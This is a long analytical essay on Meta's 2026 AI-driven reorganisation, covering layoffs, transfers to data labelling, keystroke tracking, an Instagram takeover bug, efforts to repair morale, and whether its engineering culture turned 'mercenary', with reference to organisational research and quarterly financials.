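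In the letter, Meta blamed a bug in "a separate code path" and said the AI tool had "functioned as intended". This is a fair technical point, since a system that resets passwords should check the address whatever request a chatbot sends. Meta did not explain in the letter who or what wrote the faulty code, or how it passed review.

People inside Meta told Orosz that AI-generated changes reviewed only by AI had been very common for about two months, and that the change behind the takeover looked like one of them. He also blames the loss of around half of Instagram's Trust and Safety team, which would normally have watched for such attacks. His account is plausible, but Meta has not confirmed it, and the change's resemblance to the others is far from proof. Whittaker (2026) wrote in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that the circumstances behind the abuse were still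 unclear.

The dates support only part of Orosz's account. He dates the incident to 30 May, and some reports place it in June, but those are the dates when it became widely known. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, so the faulty code must have existed by 17 April. The forced transfers out of product teams began later in April and the layoffs followed in May, so neither could have caused the bug. Meta was already pressing engineers to use AI, but the news that managers would check token counts could not have caused the bug either, because engineers heard it when Meta confirmed the layoffs later in April.

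Understaffing is a much better explanation for why Meta took 44 days to notice the attacks. The Trust and Safety team was losing people during most of that time, and Orosz writes that Meta seemed to learn of the attacks from complaints on social media. Spotting patterns like 20,000 resets to unfamiliar addresses is that team's job, though even a fully staffed team might have missed them, since each attack looked like a user recovering a lost account.

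### Why employees might keep know-how to themselves

Meta also needed its employees to share their knowledge of how to do the job, which no metric captures well. Engineers who believe an AI agent will use this knowledge to replace them have a reason to keep it to themselves.

Suppose an engineer knows many unwritten rules about an old payment system. Explaining them to an agent would save the company $150,000 but raise the engineer's chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points. If losing the job would cost the engineer $200,000, the expected cost of explaining the rules is $20,000. A better rating worth $5,000 would not cover that, so the engineer says nothing and the company forgoes the $150,000 in savings.

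Both sides would gain if the company paid the engineer $30,000 for the knowledge. But the company doesn't know what the engineer knows until the engineer explains it, and afterwards it no longer has to pay. It also can't easily tell a complete explanation from one that leaves out the difficult parts. Job security avoids both problems. If the engineer trusts a promise that cuts the added risk of dismissal to 2 percentage points, the expected cost of sharing falls to $4,000, and the better rating is enough to outweigh it.

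Lorne Carmichael and Bentley MacLeod made a related argument about Japanese manufacturers in *Multiskilling, Technical Change and the Japanese Firm* (1993). Workers who can do only one job have good reason to resist a change that makes it unnecessary. If a company trains people for several jobs, it can move them when one disappears, so its promise to keep them is more believable. Workers can then suggest ways to save labour without putting themselves out of work.

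Meta's engineers used to learn how the whole company worked in their first weeks and could change teams easily. The forced transfers also kept thousands of people employed, and Meta says that redeployment was always an alternative to layoffs. But it dismissed about 8,000 people in the same week that it announced moves for 7,000, so employees could not count on being transferred instead of dismissed.

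The argument applies less well to the engineers in Applied AI who wrote training exercises. There were 4,000 to 5,000 of them, so one person's exercises made almost no difference to whether agents became good enough to replace anyone. If the exercises of 4,500 engineers together raised each engineer's chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points, one engineer's own exercises would add about $9 to their expected loss, far less than a bad rating would cost them. Engineers who resented the work might still have done it carelessly, but they had little to gain from sabotaging it.

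Someone who is the only expert on a system has much more to protect. Recording keystrokes and mouse clicks could capture some of that person's work without their cooperation, but little about why they chose one fix over another. Meta also created a human-resources tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent", according to TechSpot, and planned to spend part of the savings from job cuts on large pay packages for top AI engineers. If managers judged who was irreplaceable partly by what nobody else knew, employees would have had one more reason not to write down what they knew.

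No published account describes an engineer at Meta deliberately withholding knowledge, although anyone who did so would be unlikely to disclose it. Meta says that data from Applied AI helped to train a model it released in July, so at least some of the exercises were good enough to use. Meta's teams lost the know-how they are known to have lost because Meta moved the experts to data labelling.

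## What Meta did to repair morale

From June 2026, Meta relaxed some of the policies that had angered its employees, admitted it had introduced them badly, and spent more on office perks. In July and August, it told the public that AI should empower people rather than replace them. Most of these measures gave employees little reason to think their jobs were safe from AI.

| Measure | Date | Grievance |
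|---|---|---|
| **Working conditions** | | |
| Pauses in keystroke tracking, and exemptions | 2 June | Privacy, battery life, home internet use |
| Limit of about 20 direct reports per manager | Mid-June | Managers with up to 50 reports |
| Applied AI engineers may apply for other roles | Mid-June | Forced reassignment |
| Suspension of keystroke tracking | 22 June | Exposure of staff data |
| Return of some engineers to their old teams | By late August | Forced reassignment |
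| End of token counts in performance reviews | Early September | Pressure to use AI for its own sake |
| **Communication** | | |
| Zuckerberg's memo on "mistakes" | 12 June | Distress over the reorganisation |
| Bosworth's "atrocious" memo | Mid-June | Poor explanation, lost trust |
| "Betting on people" advertisement | July | Fear of AI |
| Zuckerberg's essay on AI | 10 August | Fear of AI |
| **Perks** | | |
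| Snacks, travel, events and a hackathon | Mid-June | Low morale in general |

Zuckerberg's promise of no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 did more for job security than anything in the table, but only until the end of the year.

### Keystroke tracking

Meta made its first concession in a memo from Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in its AI lab. Employees could pause the mouse-tracking tool's recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, Paul reported in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026). People who handled sensitive material and remote workers with bandwidth or charging problems were eligible for exemptions, according to the news site DIGIT.

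Kasriel acknowledged complaints about personal data, battery life and control over when the software ran. The passage Paul quotes does not mention employees' fear that they were training their own replacements. The pauses did not address that fear either, because someone who stopped the recording to check a bank account was still recorded at work for the rest of the day, and an agent would learn from that work. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* concluded that Meta considered the tracking necessary and the protest a communication problem.

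The petition against the programme had more than 1,500 signatures around the time of the memo and later passed 1,800, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Its organisers wanted Meta to scrap the software "entirely, immediately, forever". The pauses clearly had not ended the opposition, though the later figure doesn't prove that it was spreading, because a petition's count can only grow.

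Meta suspended the programme on 22 June, after an engineer discovered that anyone at the company could read data the software had collected, including private conversations and performance data. TechRadar's *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech* adds that the data allegedly included unencrypted tax and medical information. It also reports that some employees still saw the software running during the pause. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

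Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* stresses that the leak, not the staff's objections, caused the suspension. Employees therefore got most of what they had asked for, but didn't learn whether Meta would have agreed to it without the leak.

Meta says participation will be optional if the programme returns. That would address most of the privacy objection but not the fear of being replaced, because an agent trained on volunteers' recordings could also do the work of people who refused.

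### Reassigned engineers and their managers

In June Meta proposed letting engineers in Applied AI apply for other roles in the company, according to Tech Brew. Some reassigned engineers later returned to their previous teams, according to Politis, which cites the Reuters investigation. Meta has not published how many returned.

These returns were the measure most likely to change what engineers expected. When Meta sends an expert back to a system, it gives up someone who was producing training data, which suggests it still needs a person in the old job. But permission to apply for a role is much weaker than a right to return, and engineers who did go back could still expect Meta to reconsider once agents improved.

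The limit on direct reports addressed the demands on managers' time. A manager who gives each person half an hour a week needs 25 hours for 50 people and 10 hours for 20. The limit also conflicts with the "AI-Native Playbook", in which one unit head oversees 30 to 50 builders. If Meta applied the limit to those units, each would need two or three managers, which would restore some of the middle management that Project OT was supposed to remove.

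In June, Orosz thought Meta might have a short time to return to normal by undoing the data-labelling assignments and the tracking. By late August, Meta had suspended the tracking and reversed some of the assignments, yet he still described the culture as mercenary. He may have thought Meta had done too little or acted too late, or he may have been hearing from people who were already leaving.

### Snacks, travel and a hackathon

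The perks attracted the most ridicule. Meta promised better "microkitchens", the snack areas in its offices, and larger budgets for travel and events. Zuckerberg also suggested a team-building hackathon, a short event where people build projects together, but Tech Brew says the suggestion was poorly received. In *Meta lays off thousands, monitors workers, increases the snack budget*, Weisberger (2026) compared the perks to the melon bar in *Severance*, a television series in which an office rewards workers with trivial treats.

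Some of this spending could have helped a little. One employee in Applied AI had complained of barely interacting with anyone, and a travel or events budget lets people meet their colleagues. But Meta could have offered the same perks whether or not it planned to replace its employees, so employees could learn nothing about their future from them.

### When apologies restore trust

Bosworth admitted that Meta had explained its vision badly. Research on trust suggests that the effect of such an admission depends on what people think went wrong.

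Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. Participants watched a recorded job interview with an accountant who faced an accusation of having filed an incorrect tax return in a previous job. The experiments varied two things:

1. **The failure.** Some participants heard that the accountant had not known the tax rules well enough, which is a failure of competence. Others heard that the accountant had filed the wrong figures on purpose to please a client, which is a failure of integrity.
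2. **The response.** The accountant either apologised or denied responsibility.

Participants then rated how much they trusted the accountant. An apology restored more trust than a denial after a failure of competence, but a denial restored more after a failure of integrity.

The researchers attribute this to how people judge evidence. Capable people sometimes make mistakes, so one error is weak evidence of incompetence, and an apology suggests that the person will do better. But people tend to think that only a dishonest person cheats, so they take an apology for cheating as confirmation of dishonesty. The experiments also found that when evidence came out later, an apology left more trust than a denial if the evidence showed guilt, and less if it showed innocence.

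Meta's employees could have seen failures of competence or of integrity. Confusing announcements, managers with 50 direct reports and a tracking system that exposed private data suggest incompetence. Calling a report of large layoffs "speculative" while planning large layoffs looks more like a failure of integrity.

Many of their complaints fit neither category well. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) names a third basis of trust, benevolence, which is the belief that someone wants to do you good apart from any profit to themselves. Engineers who felt that Meta treated them as "commodities", or who believed it was using them to train their replacements, were mainly questioning its benevolence. Kim and colleagues did not test failures of benevolence, but these probably resemble failures of integrity, since both make people worry about the other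 side's intentions.

Bosworth apologised for a failure of competence, the kind of failure for which apologies work best. His apology should have helped with employees who thought Meta had a sensible plan but had explained it badly. It did not address the more serious concern of those who thought Meta meant to replace them. Denying that intention would also have been risky, because the 60% scenarios became public in August.

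The participants had known the accountant for a few minutes, while Meta's employees had years of experience with their leaders and their own jobs at stake. The experiments are therefore a better guide to which kind of apology works than to how much trust an apology can restore.

Actions seem to repair trust more than words do. *When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson, Daniels and Murnighan, 2002) studied a repeated game in which cooperation broke down. Apologies and explanations helped restore it, but making real amends helped significantly more. *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression* (Dirks, Kim, Ferrin and Cooper, 2011) found that such actions work to the extent that people see them as a sign of repentance. Meta's suspension of tracking was a poor sign of repentance because a data leak had forced it, but letting engineers return to their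 teams was a better one.

### Whether the decisions or the explanation were at fault

Meta largely stood by the reorganisation, and management had a reasonable case for it. Meta's models lagged behind those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, skilled engineers could produce the training data it needed, and the people it transferred kept their salaries. Employees who could not see what their exercises achieved might have found the work more bearable if someone had shown them.

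There is good evidence that explanations matter this much. Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) studied a manufacturer that cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two plants. Management explained the reasons at length and with evident regret at one plant, but gave only a short announcement at the other. Theft rose at both plants, but much more at the one with the short announcement.

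That manufacturer, however, could explain everything without alarming anyone further, because the cut was temporary and caused by lost business. A full explanation at Meta would have included Project OT. Employees also understood some of the vision well, and many of them objected to the future described in Bosworth's earlier memo, in which agents would do most of the work.

Orosz argues that the Reuters investigation proved these employees right. He writes that Meta's AI initiatives aimed to lay off as many of them as possible without changing overall productivity. The documents support the employees' suspicion that Meta wanted agents to take over much of their work. But Orosz goes too far in saying that Meta aimed to lay off as many as possible, since the scenarios included moving people to other jobs.

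The investor Saanya Ojha takes a position between the two in *Let Them Eat Snacks*. Ojha thinks Meta was right to move fast but wrong to assume that speed required making employees feel "disposable, disoriented, and conscripted". Ojha calls the perks "corporate Febreze", after the air freshener.

This view of the transfers seems the most convincing, because Meta could have pursued the same goal in other ways, for example by asking for volunteers and paying them extra. A $50,000 bonus for each of 4,500 engineers would have cost $225 million, about a fifth of what Meta spent on severance for the May layoffs. Meta might still not have found enough volunteers, but at least one engineer in the unit enjoyed the work.

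Meta's decisions to let engineers return to their old teams and to limit how many people a manager oversees also count against the idea that it had only explained its policies badly. It would have had no need for these concessions if it believed the policies were right and merely misunderstood.

### The "betting on people" campaign

In late July, Zuckerberg rejected what he called a dystopian vision of AI and said the technology should empower people (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI should empower people, not replace them*). An advertisement released at about the same time included the line "We're betting on people, and we like those odds" (Hall, 2026, *Meta bets on people in a wildly optimistic AI promo*). Its soundtrack was David Bowie's "Five Years", an odd choice for an optimistic film because the song is about the approaching end of the world. Critics in AdNews' *Meta's 'The future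 is for everyone'* (2026) objected that the campaign avoided discussing whom AI might displace.

Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, about 6,500 words long, followed on 10 August. In it, he writes that "invention, not automation" will be the greatest contribution of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. He predicts more employment over time. Illingworth (2026), in *Meta Says The Future of AI Is For Everyone (It Isn't)*, points out that the essay cites no sources.

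The campaign was the only measure that dealt directly with replacement, but employees who believed it would still have learned little about their own jobs. Total employment can grow while Meta's shrinks, for example if former employees start their own companies. Zuckerberg also says that people are starting to be able to realise their ideas without having to "build large teams", which is less encouraging for employees on large teams than for founders.

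The timing was also unfortunate, because sixteen days after the essay appeared, employees could read in the Reuters investigation that Meta had considered cutting some of their teams by 60%. The campaign was aimed at least as much at the public as at staff, and it may have succeeded with the public, but employees were best placed to compare it with what Meta had planned.

### What is known about the autumn

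Neither Meta nor the press had published a later Pulse result by early December 2026, so there is no public survey data on whether morale recovered. If Meta runs the survey every six months, the next result should come around the start of 2027.

In the latest report on the tracking, from mid-September, Business Standard wrote that the programme was still suspended but not cancelled. Meta had not explained how it had used the recordings or whether it had trained any models on them.

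An overall Pulse score would not show which measures worked, because Meta introduced so many within a few weeks. Comparing engineers who returned to their old teams with those still in Applied AI would be more informative, although the comparison could be skewed if managers asked for their best people back first. If morale recovered only among those who returned, getting their old work back probably mattered more than the memos and snacks, which reached both groups.

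## Is "mercenary culture" an accurate description?

The description is partly right. Pay is probably a more important reason for senior engineers to stay at Meta than it was in 2025. But money and personal ratings already motivated much of the company before the layoffs, and some of what Orosz calls mercenary looks more like low morale.

Orosz made the argument in August, in *Meta’s self-inflicted resignation-wave*, and again in September. Put together, it has five steps:

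1. Employees cannot control whether their jobs end up on a list of cuts.
2. It therefore makes sense for them to earn as much as possible while they wait.
3. Employees with good offers elsewhere leave.
4. Those who remain stay for the money, for a visa or for lack of a better option.
5. Competitors whose staff believe in a mission then out-execute the company.

In August, Orosz only wondered whether Meta had made this mistake, and he acknowledged that people who work mainly for money can have an "OK engineering culture". By September, he was writing that Meta creates a mercenary culture "knowingly or not".

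### Missionaries and mercenaries

The contrast between mercenaries and missionaries in business goes back at least to John Doerr, a venture capitalist whose firm, Kleiner Perkins, backed Amazon and Netscape. Knowledge at Wharton's *Mercenaries vs Missionaries* reports a talk he gave in San Francisco in March 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom. Doerr said that missionaries lead the best new companies. In his account, mercenaries are driven by paranoia, pursue quick gains and watch their competitors and financial statements, while missionaries are driven by passion, prepare for a long effort and watch their customers. He said missionaries know that money matters but mainly want their work to mean something.

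In a later talk, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Mercenaries and Missionaries* (2005), Doerr linked the idea to Randy Komisar's book *The Monk and the Riddle*, which separates drive from passion. Doerr also came to regret calling the internet the largest legal creation of wealth in history, because the remark may have drawn mercenaries to Silicon Valley. Techdirt's *John Doerr Regrets Remark* points out that he later funded a number of them.

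Doerr used "mercenary" to describe founders and leaders, while Orosz applies it to employees. An engineer can do excellent work for a missionary founder and still care mostly about the salary. Doerr associated mercenaries with paranoia, so if Orosz is right that Zuckerberg is "paranoid" about a startup overtaking him, Zuckerberg might fit Doerr's description better than anyone else at Meta.

Meta had also faced this accusation before. In mid-2025, after it hired several researchers from OpenAI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff in a memo that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", according to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’*. Altman was hardly neutral, and he said in the same memo that OpenAI was reassessing pay for its whole organisation.

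### Profit centers and cost centers

Orosz links the mercenary culture to a change in how Meta treats engineering, which he says went from a profit center to a cost center "pretty much overnight". The Pragmatic Engineer's *Profit Centers vs Cost Centers at Tech Companies*, from July 2022, defines a profit center as a team or organisation that directly generates revenue, such as Google's advertising business. A cost center, such as a team of engineers who keep products in line with privacy law, generates no revenue directly, but the company needs it to operate. The classification also depends on perception. Google's search team sells no advertising, but Google's leaders probably see it as a profit center because searches give the company somewhere to show ads.

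Orosz writes that engineering at Meta is now "officially" a cost center, but he cites no Meta document or accounting change. In the strict sense, Meta's engineers cannot have changed from a profit center to a cost center overnight, because those who build its advertising systems bring in revenue just as they did in March. Orosz seems to be using the term more loosely. *What does it mean to be a cost center?* explains that people in technology often use it for a department that gets too little money and has to justify its requests more thoroughly than others do.

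In this looser sense, Orosz has a point about the product and infrastructure teams, which lost people while the company was earning record revenue, but he is less convincing about engineering as a whole. Chief financial officer Susan Li said in October 2025 that pay would be the second-largest cause of Meta's cost growth in 2026, mainly because of AI and other technical hires (CFO Dive, 2025). Meta seems to have started valuing some engineers more and others less.

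### What would set a mercenary culture apart

A workforce is mercenary if pay is the main thing that keeps people there and decides what they work on, a definition precise enough to test. *A Three-Component Conceptualization of Organizational Commitment* (Meyer and Allen, 1991) makes a similar distinction between employees who stay because they want to, because they feel they ought to, and because leaving would cost them too much. Mercenary employees are those in the third group for whom that cost is money.

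People's reasons for staying with an employer predict how they behave at work. Meyer, Stanley and colleagues (2002) combined 155 samples in *Affective, Continuance, and Normative Commitment to the Organization*. Wanting to stay had a correlation of about 0.32 with helping colleagues and doing other work outside the job description, while staying because they would lose too much by leaving had a correlation of about zero.

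Low morale, high pay and job insecurity can each look like a mercenary culture from outside, but they predict different things:

| | Effort | Helping colleagues | Tenure | Response to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercenary culture | High on work that pays, low on the rest | Only if it helps their rating | Until someone pays more | Strong |
| Low morale | Low on most work | Less than before | Shorter for people with other offers | Weak, because money leaves the complaint in place |
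| High pay alone | Normal or high | Normal | Longer | Weak for small differences |
| Job insecurity alone | High on visible work, low on long projects | Less, if colleagues compete for the same jobs | Shorter, as people look for safer work | Prefer cash now to shares that vest later |

Job insecurity is the easiest explanation to confuse with greed, because it makes people think about the short term. Suppose learning an old internal system takes effort that an engineer values at $40,000 and earns them $10,000 a year through better ratings for as long as they stay. If they have a 10% chance of losing the job each year, they can expect to stay about ten years and gain $100,000. At 30%, they can expect to stay a little over three years and gain about $33,000, so learning the system is no longer worth the effort, even though the engineer is no greedier than before.

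Inflated token counts don't show that Meta's engineers are mercenaries, because engineers afraid of losing their jobs would inflate them too. A credible job guarantee with no raise would distinguish the two groups, because only the frightened engineers would change their behaviour.

How hard employees work is a better test of the "mercenary culture" claim. People who work mainly for money should be working hard at Meta, since good ratings bring more of it. But the AI infrastructure engineer who wrote to Orosz described "almost zero productivity across teams", which fits low morale much better. One engineer's impression of many teams is weak evidence, but Orosz relies on the same person's account elsewhere in his argument.

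Responses to pay varied. One engineer told Orosz in June that an extra share grant had helped him decide to leave as soon as possible, because he felt bitter about having no control over his work. Another, forced into data labelling, was ready to join Google for less money. These two did not behave like mercenaries, but the engineer who postponed starting a company until the January share grants did, at least for a few months.

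### Whether the steps hold

The claim that employees have no control over layoffs seems to conflict with Orosz's own reporting. In June he described engineers trying to beat their peers on every metric to avoid a bad rating, which makes sense only if they think a good rating protects them. The claim and that belief can both be partly true, because a high rating may protect someone when a manager has to choose within a team, but not when Meta removes the whole team.

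Expecting to be dismissed is also not necessarily a reason to concentrate on earning money. Salaried engineers have few ways to raise their pay quickly, apart from getting a better rating or threatening to resign. They may gain more by learning skills that other employers want, or by leaving. Orosz himself argues that it makes sense to start interviewing elsewhere after large layoffs. If enough people took that advice, resignations would become a problem for Meta before a mercenary culture could develop.

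The claim that people with options leave has better support, at least for some senior engineers. Interviewing.io, which prepares people for interviews at large technology companies, also had many more sign-ups from Meta in May than a year earlier. But not everyone who prepares for interviews resigns, and people who fear a layoff have reason to prepare even if they want to stay.

Orosz's list of reasons for staying is incomplete. The infrastructure engineer also listed relationships with colleagues and knowledge of Meta's systems, and a supportive new manager was enough to keep this engineer for a month. An undated Glassdoor article quotes Lori Goler, who ran human resources at Facebook, naming pride in the work as one of the biggest reasons people stayed. Goler had an interest in saying so and was describing a much earlier company, but some people at Meta probably still felt that way in 2026.

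The list also combines people in very different positions. A mercenary works for the highest bidder, so they need more than one bidder. An engineer who stays because of a visa, or because they have no other offer, has little bargaining power and may care a great deal about the work. If Meta lost its mercenaries to better-paying rivals and kept the people who could not leave, its culture would have a different problem from the one Orosz names.

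### Meta before 2026

Orosz's own writing from 2022 makes it hard to say that the mercenary culture began with Project OT. He described a company so focused on individual impact that some people pursued "short-term, measurable wins" and assumed teamwork would benefit them less. *Inside Meta's Engineering Culture* (Orosz, 2022) has one part on "the individualistic culture" and another on the multipliers that tied pay to personal performance.

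Poor ratings were already a serious threat. In *Dotcom Bust Vibes* (2022), Orosz reported that 10–15% of engineers up to the senior grade were told each year that they met only "most" expectations. Two such ratings in a row put an engineer on a formal improvement plan. When Zuckerberg said that summer that he was "turning up the heat", a senior engineer told Orosz that "the heat has always been on".

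Some people also used to stay mainly for the money. Orosz (2025), in *Is Big Tech becoming more cutthroat?*, recalls that some engineers at Google, Microsoft and Facebook did comparatively little while they waited for large share grants to vest, which people called "rest and vest".

The fullest account of the years just before Project OT comes from Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta from 2022 until February 2026. In *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*, Saxe (2026) recalls counting the days between share payouts and thinking about quitting after almost every one. Saxe never sensed a company-wide purpose, and describes individual ambition taking its place. Long-serving colleagues privately doubted the value of Meta's products, although their old internal posts showed they had once believed in them.

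The same account also contains good evidence against the word "mercenary". Saxe calls Meta the most exciting engineering culture of their career and describes bonding over craft, open debate and small teams with their own missions. Saxe left right after a promotion, giving up a large financial reward to start a company. One person's memories cannot show what tens of thousands of people wanted, and Saxe published them on the day of the May layoffs, when it was easy to see the past as a decline. But Saxe had left before the forced transfers and the layoffs, so neither can explain the counting of days.

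Meta then increased its financial incentives. CFO Dive, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that Meta recruited more than 50 AI researchers and engineers in 2025 and that some offers reached $100 million. In January 2026, Meta announced a review system that would give top performers bonuses of up to 300%, apparently of the standard amount. About 3% of employees might get the lowest rating and no bonus, according to Fortune's *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (2026).

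In October 2022, Orosz's Pragmatic Engineer article *Will Facebook / Meta do engineering layoffs?* warned that a company's first layoffs have "a devastating impact on the culture", and Meta's first layoffs came the next month. Yet in 2026 he wrote that Meta's high-performance engineering organisation had survived until around April. Either the culture recovered from the first layoffs or they did less harm than he expected.

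The most convincing version of his claim is that Meta removed reasons to stay other than pay. Before 2026, an engineer who cared about money and one who cared about the work could both be happy there, because Meta paid well and let people choose their teams. The forced transfers took away much of that choice. Money could then become a more important reason for engineers to stay, even if they cared about it no more than before.

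### Whether pay displaces other motives

High pay could also weaken people's interest in the work itself. Psychologists usually test this by giving people enjoyable puzzles, promising some of them a reward, then timing how long they keep going once the reward has ended. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 such experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. People who had expected a reward for doing the task, finishing it or doing it well spent less of their free time on it afterwards, while people who had been praised spent more.

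Cameron and Pierce (1994) had reached a more favourable conclusion about rewards in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation*, finding no overall loss of interest across 96 experiments except when people expected a tangible reward merely for taking part. The disagreement is largely about which experiments to combine and how. Either way, spending a few minutes on a puzzle in an experiment is very different from working for years in a well-paid job.

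Research on work performance also suggests that pay and interest can coexist. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), Edward Lazear studied Safelite, a company that replaces car windscreens, as it moved its installers from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. Output per worker rose 44%. About half of the gain came from the same people doing more, and much of the rest from a change in who worked there. Pay can therefore change a workforce by attracting and keeping different people, even if nobody's motives change. Orosz's argument is similar, except that he expects the better people to leave.

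*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) reviewed 183 studies and found that people's interest in a task still predicted how well they did when they also had incentives. Interest was the better predictor of quality, and incentives of quantity. These findings are at least consistent with Meta producing far more code without a matching rise in finished features.

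High pay alone therefore probably doesn't explain what happened at Meta, where engineers had for years been both well paid and interested in their work. Deci and colleagues think rewards do the most harm when people feel controlled by them. Token counts and rating quotas fit that description better than a large salary does.

### Whether Meta was out-executed

Orosz's prediction that mission-driven teams will out-execute Meta has some support from research. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019), which used about 500,000 employee survey responses, found that companies later performed better if their employees, especially middle managers and professionals, had a sense of purpose and also thought management was clear about where the company was going. A sense of purpose alone did not predict better results. Bosworth admitted that Meta was weak on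 clarity.

Meta's AI models, however, improved quickly. Orosz called Llama 4, released in April 2025, "deeply disappointing". By August 2026 he was reporting that Muse Spark ranked seventh among the most capable models, ahead of Google's Gemini at the time. Meta then launched Muse, a personal agent. On 12 October it released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, which achieved state-of-the-art results on personal and professional agent tasks, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

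This counts against a simple version of "missionaries will beat mercenaries", because Meta had built up its AI staff with some of the largest pay offers in the industry. But it is weak evidence about the infrastructure and product teams that lost engineers, and it doesn't show that the smaller teams worked. A successful model could make up for a poor reorganisation. In July Zuckerberg had said that Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", as quoted by Marneedi.

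Saxe suggests that a mercenary culture might do the most harm to products that need hundreds of people to work towards one idea. Meta struggled with such products, including its virtual-reality app, while individual ambition produced good work on things that one team could measure and improve. If Saxe is right, advertising revenue would be one of the last places for the damage to appear.

Third-quarter revenue rose 26% from a year earlier to $64.6 billion, beating the $63.3 billion that analysts expected (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). But revenue also grew 26% in the third quarter of 2025, before Project OT existed, so the growth rate is not evidence that the upheaval helped or hurt.

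Most of that revenue comes from products and advertising systems that Meta's engineers built over many years and that keep making money after some of those engineers leave. Even serious failures barely affect quarterly revenue. Meta took in about $29 million an hour in the third quarter, so a seven-hour outage of all its services, like the one in 2021, would cost it about $205 million, or 0.3% of the quarter's revenue. The Instagram takeover harmed thousands of users but probably didn't visibly affect sales.

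Operating profit fell 37%, but that is no better as a measure of culture. Meta took a charge of about $10 billion for a settlement with state attorneys general over young people's safety on its platforms, which is more than the whole fall of $7.5 billion:

| Third quarter, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 51.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Costs | 30.7 | 51.6 | 41.7 |
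| Operating profit | 20.5 | 13.0 | 22.9 |
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | 35% |

Without the settlement, operating profit would have risen about 12%. Costs would still have grown 36%, faster than revenue, in large part because of AI. Li had said a year earlier that infrastructure would be the main cause of cost growth in 2026. Capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the quarter, up from $19.4 billion. Meta spreads the cost of servers and data centers over the years it uses them, so much of this spending will reduce profits later, regardless of morale.

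Any effect of employee morale on a company's results is probably too small to see in a quarter or two. In *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?* (2011), Alex Edmans needed data from 1984 to 2009 to show that shares in the "100 Best Companies to Work For in America" returned about 3.5 percentage points a year more than their risk would predict.

At Myspace, Orosz's own example of poor execution, the effects also took years to appear in visitor numbers. Myspace grew faster than Facebook from 2003 to 2007. Facebook overtook it in April 2008, and over the next three years Myspace lost more than 40 million monthly visitors.
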